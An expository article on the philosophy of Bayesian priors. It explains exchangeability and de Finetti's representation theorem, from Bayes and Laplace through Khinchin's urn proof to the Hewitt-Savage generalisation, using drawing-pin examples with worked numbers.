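# Exchangeability and the meaning of Bayesian priors on parameters

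## The puzzle of the unknown probability

Bayesian statistics learns from data by using probabilities to express how strongly a person believes something and revising them by fixed rules as evidence comes in. Its standard problems are often simple. For example, someone repeatedly tosses a drawing pin onto a table, writes 1 when it lands point up and 0 when it lands on its side, and uses the results so far to judge what to expect of the next toss. The usual analysis introduces an unobservable quantity, the pin's own probability of landing point up, and assigns probabilities to its possible values. Statisticians and philosophers have disagreed since the 1920s about what the probabilities assigned to these values describe. Much of the disagreement concerns exchangeability, the judgement that the order of the tosses makes no difference, and a theorem that the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti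 proved about it.

### The treatment of Bayes and Laplace

The result of a toss is an observable, a quantity whose value people can find out. The usual analysis supposes that behind the tosses the pin has a fixed but unknown chance of landing point up, written θ (theta). This θ is a parameter: an unobserved quantity that labels the members of a family of probability models, here one model for each number from 0 to 1. Given a value of θ, the tosses are independent and identically distributed, or i.i.d. for short. Every toss has the same probability θ of giving a 1, and no toss tells anything about the others. A particular run of n tosses containing k ones then has probability

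θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k).

With the data held fixed and θ free to vary, this expression is the likelihood.

Statisticians of all schools use the likelihood, but they part company over θ itself. As Serafino (2016), in *On the de Finetti's representation theorem*, explains, a frequentist takes probability to be long-run frequency, treats θ as a constant and declines to give it a probability. The likelihood is highest at θ = k/n, and that proportion serves as the estimate. A Bayesian begins instead with a prior distribution π(θ), which gives the probabilities of the various values of θ before the data come in. Bayes's theorem then yields the posterior distribution, the probabilities after the data:

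π(θ | data) ∝ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) π(θ),

where ∝ means "is proportional to". The two names are relative to a batch of data, and Lindley (2000), in *The Philosophy of Statistics*, regrets them for that reason: today's posterior is tomorrow's prior. Averaging θ over the posterior gives the probability that the next toss lands point up. That figure belongs to the predictive distribution, a person's probabilities for future observables given those already seen, with no parameter mentioned.

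The method long predates the quarrel. In 1763 Richard Price sent the Royal Society an essay he had found among the papers of his late friend Thomas Bayes, a clergyman. *An Essay towards solving a Problem in the Doctrine of Chances* asks for the chance that an event's probability lies between two given limits, given only how often the event has happened and failed. Bayes imagined throwing a ball onto a level square table, where it is equally likely to stop on any two parts of equal size. A line through its resting place divides the table in two. A second ball is then thrown n times, and each throw is a success if the ball stops on a chosen side of the line. The share of the table on that side is θ, and all its values are equally probable beforehand, so the prior is flat. After p successes and q failures, the probability that θ lies between a and b is the area under the curve θ^p (1 − θ)^q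 from a to b, divided by the whole area from 0 to 1.

Most events do not have their probability set by such a table. Bayes argued that the rule still holds for an event about which people know nothing in advance. Before anyone throws a ball on the table, every number of successes from 0 to n has the same probability, 1/(n + 1). A person ignorant of some other event also has no reason to expect one count more than another, and may therefore reason "as if its probability had been at first unfixed, and then determined" as it is on the table. According to Price, Bayes first planned to assume the flat prior outright, but changed his approach because some readers might not find the assumption reasonable.

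Pierre-Simon Laplace published similar reasoning in a 1774 memoir, which *Laplace's 1774 Memoir on Inverse Probability* (Stigler, 1986) calls the first widely read presentation of the subject. In *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities* (Laplace, 1902), the English version of a later and more popular work, Laplace lets an unknown probability θ take any value from zero to one and derives what is now known as the rule of succession. If an event has happened on all n occasions so far, the flat prior gives a posterior with density (n + 1)θ^n, whose mean, (n + 1)/(n + 2), is the probability that the event happens next time. Laplace applied the rule to five thousand years of sunrises and got odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise tomorrow. He added that the odds are far greater for anyone who understands what governs the days and seasons.

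A flat prior has consequences that many people dislike. *J. B. S. Haldane's Rule of Succession* (Wagenmakers, Zabell and Gronau, 2023) works through one of them. After ten successes in ten trials, Laplace's analysis gives a probability of only 1/2 that the next eleven trials will all succeed, and the probability of an unbroken run falls towards zero as the run grows longer. In 1932 the biologist J. B. S. Haldane proposed putting a separate lump of prior probability on the hypothesis that the event never fails. If that hypothesis gets half the prior probability, the 1/2 becomes 23/24. Two people who have seen the same ten results can therefore make very different forecasts solely because they have different priors over the event's probability, which neither has observed.

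### What the prior is about

The prior in Bayes's table example is easy to understand because the parameter is the position of a ball, which anyone at the table can measure. The same is true of one of Laplace's examples, an urn holding two balls, each white or black. Someone draws a ball, puts it back, draws again, and sees white both times. This result was certain if both balls are white and had probability 1/4 if only one is. Laplace gives the two hypotheses equal prior probabilities, so their posterior probabilities are 4/5 and 1/5, and the probability of white on a third draw is 4/5 × 1 + 1/5 × 1/2 = 9/10. Both hypotheses are about the contents of the urn, which someone could inspect.

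The drawing pin has nothing comparable to inspect. An engineer can measure its weight and the length of its point, and a person unsure of those measurements can hold probabilities about them. But θ is itself a probability, and no measurement of the pin's shape is one. This is no problem for people who believe in objective chance, a probability that is a feature of the world and not of anyone's beliefs, but it is a serious one for people who hold that probability is only degree of belief. Lindley, who holds the latter view, concludes that it is wrong to speak of *the* probability of an event, because there is only your probability, given what you know. The statistician David Spiegelhalter defends a similar position in Scientific American's *Probability Probably Doesn't Exist* (2024). He observes that a thermometer can check a forecast of tomorrow's temperature, but there is no "probability-ometer",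 and so no true value to compare with a forecast of a 70 percent probability of rain.

On this view, the phrase "unknown probability" seems mistaken. If the probability that the pin lands point up is the tosser's own degree of belief, the tosser has little need for a distribution over it, because subjectivists assume that people know their own beliefs, as Poirier (2010) points out in *Exchangeability, Representation Theorems, and Subjectivity*. If it is someone else's degree of belief, it is unclear why it should matter to the tosser. If it is a property of the pin, then probabilities exist in the world and the view is false. So what could a probability distribution over an unknown probability describe?

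θ can be interpreted as the limiting frequency, the value that the proportion of point-up landings approaches as tossing continues without end. This at least relates θ to tosses, but nobody can complete an endless series of them. This interpretation also depends on the belief that the proportion settles down, which needs its own justification.

The difficulty also arises in ordinary statistical work. Bernardo and Smith (2000) observe in *Bayesian Theory* that statistical writing usually starts from a model with "unknown parameters" and sets out to infer their values. They find this start "premature and mysterious" for someone trying to represent beliefs about observables, since nothing has yet given the parameters a meaning. Laplace seems to have felt some of the same unease when he wrote in *Mémoire sur les probabilités* that problems about events of unknown probability depend on "a very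 delicate metaphysics".

### Coherence and exchangeability

A person who gives up objective chances must still follow some rules, mainly coherence. Suppose that someone will pay 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if the pin lands point up, and also 60 pence for a ticket worth £1 if it does not. A bookmaker who sells both tickets takes £1.20 and pays out exactly £1, however the pin falls. A set of bets that guarantees a loss is called a Dutch book. Lindley cites de Finetti's result that degrees of belief avoid every Dutch book exactly when they obey the rules of probability: they lie between 0 and 1, they add for events that exclude each other, and the probability that two events both occur is the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. Bayes had already linked probability to price by defining the probability of an event as the value of an expectation that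 depends on it, divided by the value of the thing expected. The betting argument assumes that each extra penny is worth the same to the bettor, which is plausible mainly for small stakes. Coherence also governs only how beliefs fit together, so a coherent person may hold wild opinions about drawing pins, and Poirier warns that coherent forecasts need not be good ones.

Coherence therefore leaves a great deal open. Ten tosses have 1,024 possible sequences of results, and a person with no further opinions to draw on needs 1,023 separate numbers to cover them. Most people would be willing to simplify. Bernardo and Smith use the drawing pin to make the point: if the conditions of the toss stay essentially constant and the time order seems irrelevant, most observers would give the sequences 011, 101 and 110 the same probability, whatever that probability is. Their beliefs are then exchangeable.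 In symbols,

P(x₁, x₂, …, xₙ) = P(x_π(1), x_π(2), …, x_π(n))

for every rearrangement π of the positions 1 to n (this π has nothing to do with the prior). Only the number of ones matters, and by Poirier's count ten numbers now do the work of 1,023. Beliefs about an unending series are infinitely exchangeable when they are exchangeable for every finite part of it.

The definition describes a symmetry in one person's beliefs, which another person may not share, and it mentions no parameter or chance. Bernardo and Smith imagine using a metal pin for the odd tosses and a plastic-coated one for the even tosses. Many people would see symmetry within each group of tosses but would hesitate to assume it across the two groups. Serafino's example is a footballer practising penalties. The order of the results carries information because the player improves, so three misses followed by two goals is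 presumably more probable than two goals followed by three misses.

Exchangeability is easy to confuse with independence, which is a much stronger condition. Beliefs about the tosses are independent when the probability of any sequence is the product of the probabilities of its separate results:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂) × … × P(xₙ).

To find the predictive probability of toss n + 1, divide the probability of all n + 1 results by the probability of the first n. Everything cancels except the last factor, and

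P(xₙ₊₁ | x₁, …, xₙ) = P(xₙ₊₁).

If someone believes the tosses are independent, past results cannot change their prediction. Someone who gives each toss a probability of one half of landing point up must still give the next toss one half after a hundred point-up landings in a row. Laplace described a case where this is right, in which the players change the coin at every throw, so past throws can give no information about future ones. Hardly anyone reasons this way about repeated tosses of a single pin with an unknown tendency to land point up.

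Yet analysts usually call the tosses i.i.d. and learn from them. This is consistent because the tosses are independent given θ, which the analyst does not know. Each result gives information about θ, and through θ about the next toss, so the tosses are dependent in the analyst's own beliefs about the observables.

### A pin with two possible chances

A small example makes the dependence visible. Suppose that θ is either 0.2 or 0.8, and that the tosser gives each value a probability of one half. The probability that the first toss lands point up is

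P(1) = 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.5,

and the probability that the first two both do is

P(1, 1) = 0.5 × 0.2² + 0.5 × 0.8² = 0.34.

The probability of a second point-up landing after a first is the probability of both divided by the probability of the first, P(1 after 1) = 0.34/0.5 = 0.68. The posterior gives the same figure. One point-up landing raises the probability that θ = 0.8 from 0.5 to 0.8, so the probability of another is 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68.

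| First two tosses | θ is 0.2 or 0.8, equal weights | Independent tosses, probability 0.5 each |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0.34 | 0.25 |
| 1, 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0, 1 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| 0, 0 | 0.34 | 0.25 |

Both columns are exchangeable, since 1, 0 and 0, 1 have equal probabilities in each. Both also give a single toss a probability of 0.5 of landing point up. Someone who believes the right-hand column keeps that probability at 0.5 however earlier tosses land, while someone who believes the left-hand column raises it to 0.68 after one point-up landing and to about 0.76 after two. The symmetry also holds in longer runs. For example, the left-hand believer gives each of the three sequences with two ones and a zero a probability of 0.08.

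The numbers 0.34, 0.16, 0.16 and 0.34 are probabilities of observable results. A person could state them without having heard of θ, and coherence would then determine the 0.68 as 0.34/(0.34 + 0.16).

Very different priors on θ can even give the same probabilities for the early tosses. The two-valued prior puts all its probability on 0.2 and 0.8, while a smooth prior over the whole range from 0 to 1, with density proportional to [θ(1 − θ)]^(−1/9), gives those exact values zero probability. Yet both priors assign the same probability to every possible sequence of three tosses. They first differ at the fourth toss. After three point-up landings, the two-valued prior gives a probability of 0.79 for another, and the smooth one gives 0.81.

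The prior can be read in two ways. On the realist reading, it is an opinion about something that exists whether or not anyone has beliefs about it. This is either the objective chance of this pin or the true model, meaning the probability model that actually generates the data. In the example, the tosser thinks the pin is one of two kinds and does not know which, and the exchangeable forecasts follow from that. Anyone who accepts this reading has to explain what a chance is and how tosses can be evidence about it.

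On the other reading, beliefs about observables come first, and θ with its prior is a convenient way of writing them down. Poirier, setting out de Finetti's position, calls parameters "mathematical fictions", and Lindley thinks it unsound to speak of the true model, except perhaps where nearly everyone agrees on one. This reading eliminates the unknown probability, but so far it rests on an example that starts from θ. It needs a proof that exchangeable beliefs about the tosses can always be written using a parameter and a prior, without assuming either at the start.

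## De Finetti's theorem, 1924 to 1937: how symmetric beliefs yield a parameter and a prior

De Finetti presented a proof of his theorem in 1928. The English philosopher W. E. Johnson and the French mathematician Jules Haag had each arrived at the idea of exchangeability in 1924, but neither proved the full result.

### Johnson, Haag and de Finetti

The philosopher W. E. Johnson came to exchangeability through Laplace's rule of succession. Anyone who applies that rule to sunrises or ravens assumes that observing nature is like drawing balls from an urn, and *The Rule of Succession* (Zabell, 1989) describes a long nineteenth-century dispute over what could justify the comparison. In the third volume of his *Logic* (1924), Johnson replaced the urn with two postulates. His "permutation postulate" makes every order of the same results equally probable, which is exchangeability. His "combination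 postulate" makes every possible set of counts equally probable. If there are t kinds of outcome, and one kind has turned up m times in M observations, it follows by simple algebra that its probability next time is (m + 1)/(M + t). With two kinds of outcome, this is Laplace's rule, derived without any reference to an unknown chance. Johnson found the combination postulate hard to defend and later replaced it with a weaker one.

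The mathematician Jules Haag defined exchangeable events and attempted the general theorem in a talk at the International Mathematical Congress in Toronto in August 1924. His proof did not appear in print until 1928, and Cifarelli and Regazzini (1996) judge it incomplete in *De Finetti's Contribution to Probability and Statistics*. Haag seems to have been the first to discuss infinite exchangeable sequences, according to Kerns and Székely (2006).

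De Finetti worked independently of Haag. He had never taken a course in probability and came to it after reading a biologist's paper on Mendelian heredity. By 1928 he was working at the central statistical institute in Rome, among Italian colleagues who mostly regarded probability as some kind of frequency. He presented his theorem that year at the next congress, in Bologna, and published it at length in 1930 in *Funzione caratteristica di un fenomeno aleatorio*. He called the events "equivalent"; the word "exchangeable" came later, from either George Pólya or Maurice Fréchet. The 1930 proof relied on Fourier transforms. In 1932 the Soviet mathematician Aleksandr Khinchin found a simpler argument about urns, which de Finetti included in lectures he gave in Paris in 1935 and published in 1937, as Galavotti records in *The notion of subjective probability in the works of Ramsey and de Finetti*.

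De Finetti wanted to describe phenomena that people can observe repeatedly under the same conditions. Textbooks of his time described these observations as independent events with a constant but unknown probability. In his published lectures, *La prévision* (1937), he accepts this language for an urn of unknown composition, whose contents anyone can check, but not for a misshapen coin. No inspection would settle whether the coin's "unknown probability" of heads is 0.5 or 0.6, so de Finetti concludes that these are not real hypotheses and that nobody can assign them probabilities. The textbook description also requires a second set of probabilities, separate from a person's own, under which the tosses are independent. De Finetti considered this second set metaphysical and meaningless. He proposed to derive the usual mathematics from a symmetry in the person's own probabilities instead.

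### The theorem for zeros and ones

Suppose that a person's beliefs about an unending series of tosses are infinitely exchangeable. Then there is exactly one distribution Q over the numbers from 0 to 1 such that, for every n, any particular sequence of n results with k ones has probability

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∫₀¹ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dQ(θ).

The integral averages θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) over all values of θ, with weights supplied by Q. This is why Q is known as the mixing distribution. If Q is spread smoothly with density q(θ), then dQ(θ) stands for q(θ)dθ. If Q puts all its weight on a few values, the integral is an ordinary sum. For the tosser who thought the pin's chance was either 0.2 or 0.8, the formula becomes

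0.5 × 0.2^k × 0.8^(n − k) + 0.5 × 0.8^k × 0.2^(n − k).

The left-hand side of the theorem concerns only observable results. On the right, the likelihood has appeared, and Q occupies the place of the prior. Q also has a meaning in terms of tosses, because the weight it gives to values up to θ is a limit of the person's own probabilities:

Q(θ) = lim P(the proportion of ones in the first N tosses is at most θ), as N → ∞,

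at every θ where Q has no jump. Q is therefore the person's distribution for the proportion of ones in a very long series.

The reverse implication is much easier to prove. Tosses that are i.i.d. with a known θ are exchangeable, and averaging over θ preserves the symmetry, so every Q yields exchangeable beliefs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) presents de Finetti's result as the converse of this standard fact. Together, the two directions give a one-to-one correspondence between infinitely exchangeable sets of beliefs and choices of Q.

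### The urn argument

Khinchin's method of proof uses little more than counting. Bernardo and Smith give a version of it, and *The de Finetti Representation Theorem*, a set of McGill University course notes, shows the algebra in full.

To find the probability of a particular sequence of n results, imagine that the tossing continues until there are N results in all, with N much larger than n. Let S be the number of ones among the N. The person does not know S but has a probability for each of its possible values, 0 to N. By the ordinary rules of probability,

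P(x₁, …, xₙ) = Σ P(x₁, …, xₙ | S = M) × P(S = M),

where the sum runs over all values M from 0 to N.

Exchangeability determines the first factor in each term. Given that there are M ones among the N results, every arrangement of them is equally probable. The person's probabilities are then the same as if the results were N balls in an urn, M of them marked 1 and the rest marked 0, and somebody drew them out one by one without putting any back. The first ball is a 1 with probability M/N, and if it is, the second is a 1 with probability (M − 1)/(N − 1). In general, a sequence with k ones and n − k zeros has probability

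[M(M − 1)…(M − k + 1)] × [(N − M)(N − M − 1)…(N − M − n + k + 1)] / [N(N − 1)…(N − n + 1)],

with k factors in the first bracket, n − k in the second and n in the denominator. Two people with exchangeable beliefs must agree on this expression, however much they disagree about pins. Their opinions enter only through P(S = M).

The argument so far already gives a complete theorem about N tosses, which Zabell calls the finite de Finetti representation. Exchangeable beliefs about N tosses are the same as beliefs about an urn picked at random from N + 1 urns, one for each possible number of ones, and then emptied ball by ball. The representation is unique. It also avoids de Finetti's objection to unknown probabilities, because the unknown quantity M is the number of ones, which anyone could count after the last toss.

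The i.i.d. form appears when N grows while n stays fixed. Taking two balls from a large urn hardly changes its composition, so drawing without replacement is almost the same as drawing with replacement. The table shows this for an urn in which 60% of the balls are ones.

| Balls in the urn | Ones | First two are 1, 1 | First two are 1, 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 0.3333 | 0.2667 |
| 100 | 60 | 0.3576 | 0.2424 |
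| 1,000 | 600 | 0.3598 | 0.2402 |
| Limit | 60% | 0.36 | 0.24 |

The limits are 0.6 × 0.6 and 0.6 × 0.4, the probabilities for independent tosses with θ = 0.6. For two ones, the gap between the finite urn and the limit is exactly θ(1 − θ)/(N − 1), where θ is the proportion M/N. For longer sequences, the long expression above also approaches θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) as N grows, and the error shrinks uniformly in θ. So when N is large, the probability of the sequence is very nearly the average of θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) over the person's distribution for the proportion of ones in N tosses.

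The last step is to find a limit for this distribution as N increases. Helly's theorem guarantees that any infinite sequence of distributions on the interval from 0 to 1 has a subsequence that converges to some distribution, here called Q. The probability of the original n results doesn't depend on N, so the approximate equality becomes exact in the limit, and the representation follows. This step requires an infinite series of tosses because N must be able to grow without bound. With a fixed number of tosses, the argument gets only as far as the urns, and an exact Q may not exist.

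Uniqueness comes from looking at unbroken runs. Setting k = n in the theorem gives

P(n ones in a row) = ∫₀¹ θ^n dQ(θ),

which is the nth moment of Q, and the full list of moments determines a distribution on the interval from 0 to 1. Two people who agree about the probability of every unbroken run therefore have the same Q and agree about every other sequence too. The other probabilities follow by subtraction. For instance, P(1, 1, 0) is P(1, 1) − P(1, 1, 1), which for the two-valued pin is 0.34 − 0.26 = 0.08. Uniqueness also means that every convergent sub-list has the same limit, so the whole list of distributions converges to Q.

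Only beliefs about the whole unending series, covering runs of every length, determine a single Q. Beliefs about any fixed number of tosses are in general compatible with many different Qs. The two-valued and smooth priors in the earlier example, for instance, give the same probabilities for the first three tosses and differ only from the fourth on.

### A prior recovered from forecasts

The theorem can be applied to a forecaster who has no prior. Such a forecaster might never have heard of a parameter and just follow a rule that, after k ones in n tosses, the probability of a one on the next toss is (k + 1)/(n + 2). Laplace derived this rule from a flat prior, but this forecaster uses it only out of habit. Multiplying the successive forecasts gives the forecaster's probability for any sequence, including the three that have two ones and a zero.

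| Sequence | First result | Second result | Third result | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1/12 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/12 |

The agreement holds for sequences of any length. Over n tosses, the denominators are always 2, 3, …, n + 1. The ones contribute the numerators 1, 2, …, k, and the zeros contribute 1, 2, …, n − k, whatever order they fall in. Every sequence with k ones therefore has the same probability, k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!, so the forecaster's beliefs are exchangeable.

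We can find Q from the number of ones in N tosses. There are N!/[M!(N − M)!] sequences with M ones, and each has probability M!(N − M)!/(N + 1)!. The product is 1/(N + 1) for every M, so the forecaster regards all counts from 0 to N as equally probable, and the proportion of ones is spread evenly over the values 0, 1/N, 2/N and so on up to 1. The probability that this proportion is at most 0.3 is 4/11, or 0.364, for ten tosses, 31/101, or 0.307, for a hundred, and 0.3007 for a thousand. The limit is 0.3, and the same calculation at any other point between 0 and 1 shows that Q is the uniform distribution. With this Q, the theorem reproduces the original figures, since the integral of θ²(1 − θ) from 0 to 1 is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The forecaster started with no opinion about an unknown chance, but makes the same forecasts as a person with a uniform prior over such a chance.

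This resolves a puzzle from the history of the rule of succession. In 1799 the Swiss mathematicians Pierre Prevost and Simon L'Huilier studied draws without replacement from an urn with a fixed number of balls, treating every composition as equally probable. They too arrived at (k + 1)/(n + 2), whatever the size of the urn. The historian Isaac Todhunter called the agreement with Laplace "remarkable" in 1865, because the two problems seemed so different. Zabell explains that both sets of beliefs are exchangeable and give every count the same probability, so they agree about every sequence of draws until the urn is empty. No such sequence could therefore favour one set of forecasts over the other, even though one assumes an urn whose contents could be counted and the other an unknown chance.

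A forecasting rule can be coherent without having any Q. Suppose someone gives the first toss probability 1/2 of landing point up, and each later toss probability 2/3 of repeating the last result. The sequence 1, 1, 0 then has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/3 = 1/9, while 1, 0, 1 has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 1/3 = 1/18. Because the order changes the probability, the theorem does not apply. Cifarelli and Regazzini report a test that de Finetti published in 1952 for rules that use only the number of tosses and the number of ones. Beliefs that follow such a rule are exchangeable exactly when, after any earlier results, a one followed by a zero is as probable as a zero followed by a one.

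De Finetti also gave a formula in the 1937 lectures that leads from beliefs about counts to forecasts without passing through Q. Let w_j be a person's probability of getting j ones in n + 1 tosses. After k ones in the first n, the odds on a one next are

(k + 1) × w_(k+1) to (n − k + 1) × w_k.

If all counts are equally probable, the w's cancel, leaving Laplace's rule. The person with the two-valued pin assigns probability 0.34 to getting two ones in two tosses and 0.32 to getting exactly one. After a one on the first toss, the odds on another are 2 × 0.34 to 1 × 0.32, or 0.68 to 0.32, which gives the same probability of 0.68 found earlier from the posterior. Zabell regards the general rule as a watershed in the study of induction because it holds for any exchangeable series, even a finite one, and uses neither probabilities of probabilities nor a principle that makes unknown alternatives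 equally likely.

### What follows from the symmetry

If a person's beliefs are coherent and infinitely exchangeable, exactly one Q exists for them, whether or not the person has ever thought about it. Those beliefs also imply the structure of the i.i.d. model, in which, given θ, the tosses are independent and each gives a one with probability θ. This independence is a property of how the beliefs decompose, and the person need not have examined the pin and found that one toss has no physical influence on the next.

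Bayes's rule for updating follows as well. Applying the theorem to all n + m results and to the first n, and dividing, gives the probability of a continuation of m results with j ones:

P(next m results | first n results) = ∫₀¹ θ^j (1 − θ)^(m − j) dQ(θ | data),

where

dQ(θ | data) ∝ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n − k) dQ(θ).

The second line is Bayes's theorem with Q as the prior. Someone who follows the (k + 1)/(n + 2) rule and sees 1, 1, 0 has a posterior with density 12θ²(1 − θ). Its mean is 3/5, the same as the rule's forecast of (2 + 1)/(3 + 2). Coherence settles these conditional probabilities before the tosses. Bayesians ordinarily make the further assumption that the person should adopt them once the results are in.

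The posterior, like the prior, can be read in terms of future tosses. The notes from McGill University show that it is the limit, as m grows, of the forecaster's predictive distribution for the proportion of ones in the next m tosses. In the same example, the posterior probability that θ exceeds one half is about 0.69. The forecaster should therefore assign about the same probability to ones making up more than half of a very long future series, an event that can be described without θ.

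In an unending exchangeable series, seeing a one never makes another one less probable. The probability that the next two tosses both give ones is the average of θ² over the current distribution, and an average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average. Seeing a one leaves the probability of another unchanged only when all the weight is on a single value of θ, in which case the person regards the tosses as independent. Beliefs in which each success makes the next less likely, as in draws without replacement from a small urn, therefore cannot be part of an unending exchangeable series.

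*Constructive Probability, Foundations and Numerical Analysis for mathematical finance and machine learning* (2026) reads *La prévision* as making Bayesian statistics a consequence of coherence and exchangeability, with no need for a separate scheme. This is right about the framework of likelihood, prior and posterior. It is less apt for the numbers the framework produces, because those depend on Q, and exchangeability barely constrains which Q a person should have.

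The four people in the next table all have coherent and infinitely exchangeable beliefs, and all have just seen ten ones in ten tosses.

| How the person forecasts | Q | Probability of another one |
|---|---|---|
| Always 1/2 | All weight on θ = 0.5 | 0.5 |
| (k + 50)/(n + 100) | A narrow hump centred on 0.5 | 0.545 |
| (k + 1)/(n + 2) | Uniform | 0.917 |
| Haldane's rule | Half the weight on θ = 1, the rest uniform | 0.993 |

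The last row is Haldane's proposal, which puts a lump of weight on θ = 1, the possibility that the event never fails. Wagenmakers and colleagues show that after an unbroken run of n successes, this prior multiplies Laplace's figure by (n + 3)/(n + 2). A single failure would remove the lump, and from then on someone who held this prior would forecast as Laplace did. The theorem gives no grounds for preferring any of the four priors, so a critic who finds the first absurd needs a reason from elsewhere, such as knowledge of how pins behave.

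Coherence does not require anyone to judge the tosses exchangeable. *The Problem of Analogical Inference in Inductive Logic* (2016) emphasises that de Finetti did not make this symmetry a postulate of rationality. On his view, the judgement draws on what a person knows about the situation and is not a default for people who know nothing. The resulting justification of induction is therefore relative to that judgement. A person who judges the tosses exchangeable, and who does not put all their prior probability on one value of θ, ought to learn from past tosses, but someone who rejects the symmetry has made no mistake in logic.

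### The limiting frequency as an object of belief

Since Q describes beliefs about a limiting frequency, it is tempting to take the theorem as proof that the pin has one. The convergence is certainly built into exchangeable beliefs. For any such person, the expected squared difference between the proportion of ones in the first n tosses and the proportion in the first N is

P(1, 0) × (1/n − 1/N),

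where P(1, 0) is the person's probability that the first toss gives a one and the second a zero. For the follower of Laplace's rule, P(1, 0) is 1/6. This person expects the proportion to shift by about 0.04 between the hundredth toss and the ten-thousandth, and by about 0.004 between the ten-thousandth and the millionth (taking the square root of the expected squared difference in each case). De Finetti proved a stronger statement. After enough tosses, a person with exchangeable beliefs must be as confident as one likes that the running proportion will stay within any chosen margin over the next million tosses, or the next billion. On the usual axioms of probability, it follows that the proportion has a limit with probability one.

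All these probabilities are the person's own. A pin could logically give a single one, then two zeros, four ones, eight zeros, and so on in blocks that double in length. The proportion of ones in that series keeps swinging between one third and about two thirds, so it has no limit. Someone with exchangeable beliefs gives probability zero to the set of all series in which the proportion has no limit. That zero follows from the judgement of symmetry and is not evidence about the pin's future results.

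The same qualification applies to the result de Finetti valued most, which concerns why people may use past frequencies to forecast future ones. Cifarelli and Regazzini state that in a long exchangeable series, the probability of a one at the next toss will, with probability close to one, be close to the proportion of ones so far. Under Laplace's rule the two can never differ by more than 1/(n + 2). A person who always forecasts one half is practically certain, before the tossing starts, that the observed proportion will end up near one half and so match the forecast. If 9,000 of the first 10,000 tosses land point up, the forecast is still one half, far from the observed proportion of 0.9. This person considered such a result extremely improbable, but has broken no rule of coherence. The theorem therefore guarantees only that people with exchangeable beliefs expect frequencies to guide them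 well, whether or not that turns out to be true.

De Finetti had a further reservation about "probability one". The usual axioms include countable additivity, the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many mutually exclusive events add up to the probability that one of them occurs. This rules out treating every whole number as equally likely to be drawn, since each would have probability zero and yet some number is certain to come up. De Finetti thought that a coherent person may hold such beliefs, and Regazzini (2012), in *The origins of de Finetti's critique of countable additivity*, counts him among the most convinced advocates of requiring additivity only for finitely many events. The integral formula for finite sequences still holds under that weaker requirement, and Q is still the limit of the person's distributions for the proportion of ones in longer and longer series. But a quantity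 θ to which the proportion converges may not exist, and then we can't say that the tosses are i.i.d. given θ. By de Finetti's own standards, then, Q summarises forecasts about long but finite series of tosses, and θ need only be the variable in an integral.

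## From coin tosses to general data, 1938 to 1990: which symmetries yield which models

De Finetti's theorem for coin tosses covers only data with two possible outcomes, but most statistical data are measurements, such as body weights or the lifetimes of lamps. The theorem extends easily to data with a few possible outcomes. For rolls of a die, the single number θ becomes a list of the six faces' limiting frequencies, which add up to one, and Q becomes a distribution over such lists. But a measurement on a continuous scale has infinitely many possible values, so no finite list of frequencies can describe a long series of such measurements.

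### A whole distribution as the parameter

The parameter for measurements is a distribution function F, which gives for every number x the probability F(x) that a measurement is at most x. De Finetti extended the theorem to this case in his Paris lectures of 1935, published in 1937. If a person's beliefs about an unending series of measurements X₁, X₂, … are exchangeable, there is exactly one distribution Q over the possible functions F such that, for every n,

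P(X₁ ≤ x₁, …, Xₙ ≤ xₙ) = ∫ F(x₁) × … × F(xₙ) dQ(F).

The product on the right is the probability for independent measurements that all follow F, so F takes the place of the θ used for tosses.

Bernardo and Smith outline a proof that uses the empirical distribution F_N, where F_N(x) is the proportion of the first N measurements that are at most x. Suppose each weight is recorded as 1 if it is at or below some cut-off, say 70 kilograms, and as 0 if it is above. These zeros and ones are exchangeable, so the person expects the proportion of ones to approach a limit, just as for coin tosses. The limits at all the cut-offs together make up the unknown F.

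The last step connects F with the first few measurements. Suppose we write each of the first N weights on a slip of paper and draw n slips at random, replacing each before the next draw. For a given set of weights, the probability that the first slip shows at most x₁, the second at most x₂, and so on, is F_N(x₁) × … × F_N(xₙ). If no slip comes up twice, the drawn weights have the same joint probabilities as the first n weights, by exchangeability. Five draws from 1,000 slips avoid repeats 99% of the time, and this figure approaches 100% as N grows. The average of the product therefore approaches P(X₁ ≤ x₁, …, Xₙ ≤ xₙ), and the theorem follows in the limit.

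Q is then a belief about the empirical distribution of a very large sample. We don't have to suppose that anyone picks F at random, although the formula resembles a two-stage experiment in which someone does so and then samples from F. Fortini and Petrone (2024), in *Exchangeability, prediction and predictive modeling in Bayesian statistics*, warn that the usual shorthand, "i.i.d. given F", may misleadingly suggest that a true F exists.

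### How far the theorem extends

Hewitt and Savage (1955), in *Symmetric measures on Cartesian products*, used geometry to prove the theorem for much more general kinds of data. An average of two exchangeable sets of beliefs is also exchangeable, and the i.i.d. beliefs are the only exchangeable ones that are not averages of two different exchangeable sets. To see why, take exchangeable beliefs that cannot be split this way, and let B be an event about the first observation whose probability is neither 0 nor 1. The person's beliefs about the later observations given B are exchangeable, and so are those given that B fails. Their weighted average is the person's present belief about the later observations, which by exchangeability is the same as the belief about the whole series. Since this belief cannot be split, the two sets of beliefs must be the same. Learning whether B happened therefore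 doesn't change the person's beliefs about the later observations, so the first observation is independent of the rest. All other exchangeable beliefs are mixtures of the i.i.d. ones, much as every point of a triangle is a weighted average of its corners.

The proof needs some conditions on the space of possible observations. Hewitt and Savage assumed a compact Hausdorff space, and Alam (2020), in *Generalizing the de Finetti–Hewitt–Savage Theorem*, traces how later work built on their result. The theorem holds for every Polish space, which is a space where distance can be defined so that some countable set of points comes arbitrarily close to every point and no limit points are missing. It therefore covers observations that are numbers, lists of numbers or continuous curves on an interval.

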